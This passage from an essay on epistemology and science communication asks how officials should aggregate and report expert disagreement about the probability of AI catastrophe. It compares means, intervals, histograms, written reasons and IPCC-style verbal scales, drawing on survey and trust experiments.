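If uniqueness is true and the two experts have the same evidence, at least one of them has misjudged it, and both have if the evidence supports only an imprecise credence. Since neither can tell who made the mistake, each has a reason to revise their credence. Elkin and Wheeler's proposal resembles uniqueness in giving all parties to a disagreement the same set of probabilities to adopt. If permissivism is true, both experts might be reasonable, and learning that they disagree need not reveal a mistake. Each then has a better case for keeping their credence.

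Permissivism also weakens the evidential argument for imprecision. As Carr points out, a permissivist can say that unclear evidence allows several precise credences, so a person may adopt any one of them and doesn't have to adopt the whole set.

White objects to permissivism because, if the evidence allowed both belief and disbelief, taking a pill that randomly produced one or the other would be as good a way to form an opinion as thinking the question through. Meacham (2013) argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that White's arguments don't succeed. But even if Meacham is right, permissivism is easier to accept for estimates of 2% and 3% than for 0.12% and 20%. If the same evidence justifies odds that differ by a factor of 208, it is hard to see what that evidence rules out.

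Permissivism also helps the experts more than it helps an official who had no estimate before consulting them, because she has no view to stay with. She may be entitled to pick 0.12% as her personal opinion. But if she cancels a safety programme on that basis, she can't justify the decision to the public just by saying that the evidence allowed her estimate, since by her own account it also allowed 20%.

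## Does a set report the disagreement more honestly than an average?

Whatever an official ends up believing, she usually has to tell other people what the experts said. She could give parliament an average, an interval such as 0.12–20%, or every expert's answer. None of these would be a lie, so "honest" has to mean something more specific. Five tests cover most of what people seem to want from such a report:

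- It attributes to the experts only what they said.
- It shows how far apart they are.
- It shows how many of them hold each view.
- It doesn't claim knowledge that nobody has.
- It leaves readers with a correct impression.

### What averages and intervals leave out

The table gives the usual summaries for four invented panels of 100 experts.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
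| 99 say 0.12%, one says 20% | 0.32% | 0.12% | 0.12–20% |
| 50 say 0.12%, 50 say 20% | 10.06% | 10.06% | 0.12–20% |
| All say 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 say 0%, 50 say 20% | 10% | 10% | 0–20% |

A mean of 10% could come from a panel that agrees on 10% or from one in which half the experts say 0% and the other half say 20%. An interval or a plain set of opinions would show that disagreement, but not how many experts hold each view, so one dissenter in a hundred can look the same as an even split.

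The median is usually some expert's actual answer, but it can jump when a panel is split almost evenly. If 51 experts say 0.12% and 50 say 20%, the median is 0.12%. If one of the 51 switches to 20%, the median becomes 20%, while the mean rises only from about 10.0% to 10.2%.

The mean is enough if a ministry gives every expert equal weight and wants only the expected loss from a catastrophe, since the last two panels then give it the same answer. But the ministry also has to decide whether to investigate further. Finding out why half a panel says 0% and half says 20% could easily change the policy, and is more likely to do so than questioning experts who all say 10% for the same reasons.

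### Is a histogram better?

A histogram shows how many experts answered in each range, so it distinguishes all four panels. For a panel as small as the adversarial collaboration's 22 people, the organisers could print every person's answer.

A report on a larger group could give the quartiles, which divide the answers into four equal parts. Narayanan and Kapoor give these for the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The AI experts' lower quartile was 0.25%, their median 3% and their upper quartile 12%. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%, so at least three quarters of them gave a lower figure than the median AI expert. A reader could not work that out from the two medians or the full range.

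Such a histogram shows how many forecasters gave each answer, rather than how likely each answer is to be right. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. It would follow that there is a 25% chance the "true" risk is that high if exactly one expert were right and each were equally likely to be the one, but nobody has a reason to think so. The histogram's shape also depends on who was recruited. Superforecasters outnumbered AI experts in the tournament by about three to one, and inviting another 59 AI experts would change a combined histogram a lot without adding any information about AI.

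Experts may also share a bias, and then a narrow histogram shows only that they make the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this of AI researchers, who often enter the field because they believe AI can change the world and whose colleagues then reinforce the belief. Published forecasts can also influence later ones. The tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, since nobody could wait until 2100 to score them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters in a future tournament like this one could start from the published medians and adjust them slightly. The estimates would then move closer together without new evidence, and a reader might take this for growing agreement.

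### Written reasons and separate questions

Numbers alone don't show what the experts relied on. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they think policymakers should ignore researcher surveys that report only aggregate numbers. They praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasons, though the reasons didn't impress them. Some forecasters speculated that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Others thought that AI might look for resources in space, which would make it less of a threat on Earth. A minister who read these reasons could judge how much weight a figure of 3% deserves.

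Reasons also help because people interpret the same number very differently. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a figure many experts would consider terrifying. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

Lohn proposes that we keep asking experts for a probability but add the two questions behind his triplets, which are how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Two experts who both say 20% might answer these questions very differently, and a ministry would learn whether each expert was weighing strong evidence on both sides or had almost none.

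But an expert who can't justify "20%" may be no better able to justify "weak evidence for, weaker evidence against" or a range of 5–40%. Lohn concedes that the new questions are also "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and says that policymakers should be as sceptical of the answers as they are of probabilities. He recommends the questions mainly because they communicate risk better, even if they don't measure it better. A range is less likely to be wrong than a single number because it excludes fewer possibilities. However, an expert who says 5–40% is still ruling out 1%, and may have no grounds for doing so.

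The answers can also mislead people who don't know that Lohn's Plausibility includes ignorance. An expert who knows almost nothing about a possible catastrophe could rate it 99.7% plausible. Lohn expects these "alarmingly large" figures may motivate more aggressive policies. If that happens because a minister reads 99.7% as near-certainty, the report fails the fifth test badly.

### Disagreement about what could happen

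All of these formats assume that the experts are estimating the same thing. In a deep disagreement, people differ over which possibilities exist or which kinds of argument count, so a number from each side can describe the dispute poorly.

Some disagreement about AI risk is of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor note that few people changed their minds during the tournament, even though its organisers paid for persuasion, and that the follow-up study traced many disagreements to views of the world that went well beyond AI. One such difference, which Lohn highlights, is that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use. A sceptic could accept each step of an argument for catastrophe and still give the conclusion almost no weight, because she expects long arguments to contain unnoticed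 errors.

Pooling opinions is harder when one person's view leaves out a possibility that is central to another's. In *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities*, Ojea Quintana (2024) proposes a way to do this by extending Levi's idea that people find common ground by suspending judgment from probabilities to the possibilities themselves. The group works with the algebraic join of its members' views, the smallest family of events that includes everything any member can describe. His examples are scientific revolutions, in which the two sides disagree about what the theory should be about.

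An invented case shows why the result has to be imprecise. Suppose the sceptic has considered only two outcomes: people misuse AI to cause a catastrophe, at 0.12%, or life goes on. The concerned expert gives misuse 5% and takeover by AI systems pursuing their own goals 15%. The two experts' combined list has three outcomes, but the sceptic has never given takeover a probability.

One principle that Ojea Quintana shows to be compatible with his proposal is reverse Bayesianism. It requires a person who becomes aware of a new possibility to keep the relative odds of the old ones. The sceptic's odds of misuse against life going on were 1 to 832. If she gives takeover a probability t, the other outcomes share what is left in that proportion, so her total probability of catastrophe is

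t + 0.0012 × (1 − t).

At t = 5%, this is about 5.1%. But her old opinion doesn't determine t. If the group leaves t completely open, her probability of catastrophe could be anything from 0.12% to 100%, and so could the group's.

That honestly describes how little the two had settled, but a minister could do almost nothing with it. An ordinary survey would hide the problem by recording only the sceptic's probability of "catastrophe", 0.12%. The better response is to explain the takeover argument to her and ask again. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had heard such arguments for weeks and still gave low probabilities. Their disagreement was mostly about how much weight the arguments deserved, and adding possibilities to the list doesn't settle that.

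### How readers respond to ranges

People who write reports often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or were told in words that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

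The table combines the results of the four online experiments. Each figure is the difference from people who saw only the estimate, in standard deviations (the effect size d). Researchers often call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Sentence in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

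Readers noticed the range but trusted the source almost as much. On the BBC website, 1,531 people answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the number slightly more uncertain than those who saw 3.9% alone (d = 0.19), but didn't trust it significantly less. In a separate experiment on migration, people's existing attitudes to migration didn't change how they reacted to uncertainty.

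Another result is less encouraging for credal sets. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers may notice that a report gives a range but miss its width, which is the main thing an interval is supposed to convey.

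In the third experiment, a range printed beside a central estimate didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but a range on its own reduced it by about half a point on a seven-point scale, so van der Bles and colleagues recommend giving both. A credal set, however, has no central estimate. An official could print the panel's median beside the interval and describe it as a fact about the panel, but many readers would probably take it for the best estimate of the risk.

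These experiments were about measured facts, and van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with. The ranges also came from statistical error, and the articles described no disagreement. Older research on environmental health risks found more mixed reactions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants across several studies saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

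### How readers respond to experts who disagree

*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) comes closest to testing a full count. Participants saw how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from two experts, one on each side. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues when rating how far the experts agreed, even though everyone had the same complete count. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that people who read the comments were about a third less likely to think the experts had reached a consensus.

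This matters for reports that print reasons beside numbers. If 99 experts say 0.12% and one says 20%, a page with one argument from each side will make the panel look more divided than it is. An interval may well do the same, since the lone dissenter sets one of its two ends, but Koehler tested comments, not intervals. Organisers also can't assume that readers will understand a histogram. According to the University of Waterloo's *We're easily confused about what experts really think*, people had trouble absorbing and restating expert opinion even when they saw it in graphs.

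Some news organisations, including the BBC, try to avoid false balance by also saying where most experts stand, which the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* calls "weight of evidence" reporting. In research described in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, people gave less weight to climate-change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the broader consensus. Experts have no comparable consensus on AI, so a report could truthfully say only how many of them hold each view.

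Readers also care who is disagreeing. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* describes an experiment in which people rated a scientist who disputed another's claim. Average trust in the dissenter was 5.52 when the dissenter's expertise was relevant and 3.39 when it wasn't (d = 0.93). A conflict of interest had a smaller effect (d = 0.40). Readers can make such judgments from a list that identifies each respondent, for example as an AI company employee or a superforecaster, but not from an interval.

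Reporting disagreement can also have political effects. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty on the Processing*, a paper about climate projections, notes that people who believe scientists disagree about climate change are less likely to support action against it. Someone who wants stricter AI policy may therefore prefer to publish an average of 10%, and someone who opposes it may prefer to stress the disagreement. Either choice could be effective without being more honest.

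### Scoring the formats

| Test | Mean | Median | Interval | Histogram or full list | Reasons with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what experts said | No | Usually | At its ends | Yes | Yes |
| How far apart they are | No | No | Yes | Yes | If both extremes appear |
| How many hold each view | No | No | No | Yes | Only with a count |
| No claim to unknown facts | If readers see that it only describes the panel | If readers see that it only describes the panel | If nobody reads it as a confidence interval | If nobody reads it as a probability distribution | If experts admit what they are guessing |
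| Correct impression | Poor when experts disagree | Poor when experts disagree | Poor when few hold the extreme views | Good, if readers can follow it | Good on why they differ, with a risk of false balance |

The interval does better than the mean on the first two tests and no better on the third. Its main advantage is that it doesn't imply anyone knows which probability is right. The full list does at least as well on every test, because a reader can work out the mean, the median and the interval from it. If the panel answered only one yes-or-no question, the official has little reason to publish the interval without the list.

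The list doesn't include the experts' reasons, which could be added briefly, with a count of how many experts gave each. The drawback is length, because a newspaper may print only one figure, and an official who supplies a page of numbers lets the journalist choose which.

### What climate and AI assessments do

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors a standard vocabulary. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and use both ratings to express their confidence in it. On a separate likelihood scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%.

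Rating evidence and agreement separately would suit AI risk well, because it lets authors report that experts disagree without choosing a probability. The likelihood scale would be a poor fit, because the sceptic's 0.12% and the concerned expert's 20% both count as "unlikely" even though they differ by a factor of 167. Readers may also not know the scale's definitions, and van der Bles and colleagues cite research showing that people interpret words such as "likely" very differently.

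In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give no probability for losing control of AI, but write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and how people will deploy them.

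The report's contributors would have struggled to agree on a probability. Its senior advisers included Hinton, whose p(doom) is about 50%, Narayanan, who thinks such numbers are too unreliable for policy, and Dietterich, who declined to answer the AI Impacts survey. The wording is a fair example of common ground, and it doesn't attribute to the experts anything they don't believe. But "some" and "others" could describe an even split or a single dissenter, so the wording fails the third test completely, as an interval does.

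Bengio and colleagues do use forecasts elsewhere. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities, and with the OECD on four scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress. This division is sensible because people can check a forecast about capabilities within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasting capability milestones is more useful for policy than forecasting extinction.

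Verbal ratings can be ambiguous too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and concludes that this justifies continued monitoring. In Lohn's terms, weak evidence on both sides would make the same scenarios highly plausible. A minister who read both documents could think they contradicted each other even when they reflected the same view of the evidence.

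Future assessments could keep the three questions that Bengio and colleagues identify and publish a list of experts' answers to each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two experts both see a 90% chance that AI systems become capable enough to escape control. The concerned expert then sees a 50% chance that such systems would tend to escape and a 44% chance that people would deploy them where they could succeed. Multiplying the three gives about 20%. The sceptic's last two answers are 1% and 13%, which gives about 0.12%. Readers could see that the experts agree about capabilities and disagree most about how AI systems will behave. Some sceptics might refuse to answer because they distrust any estimate built from a chain of steps, and the assessment should then record the refusal and the reason.
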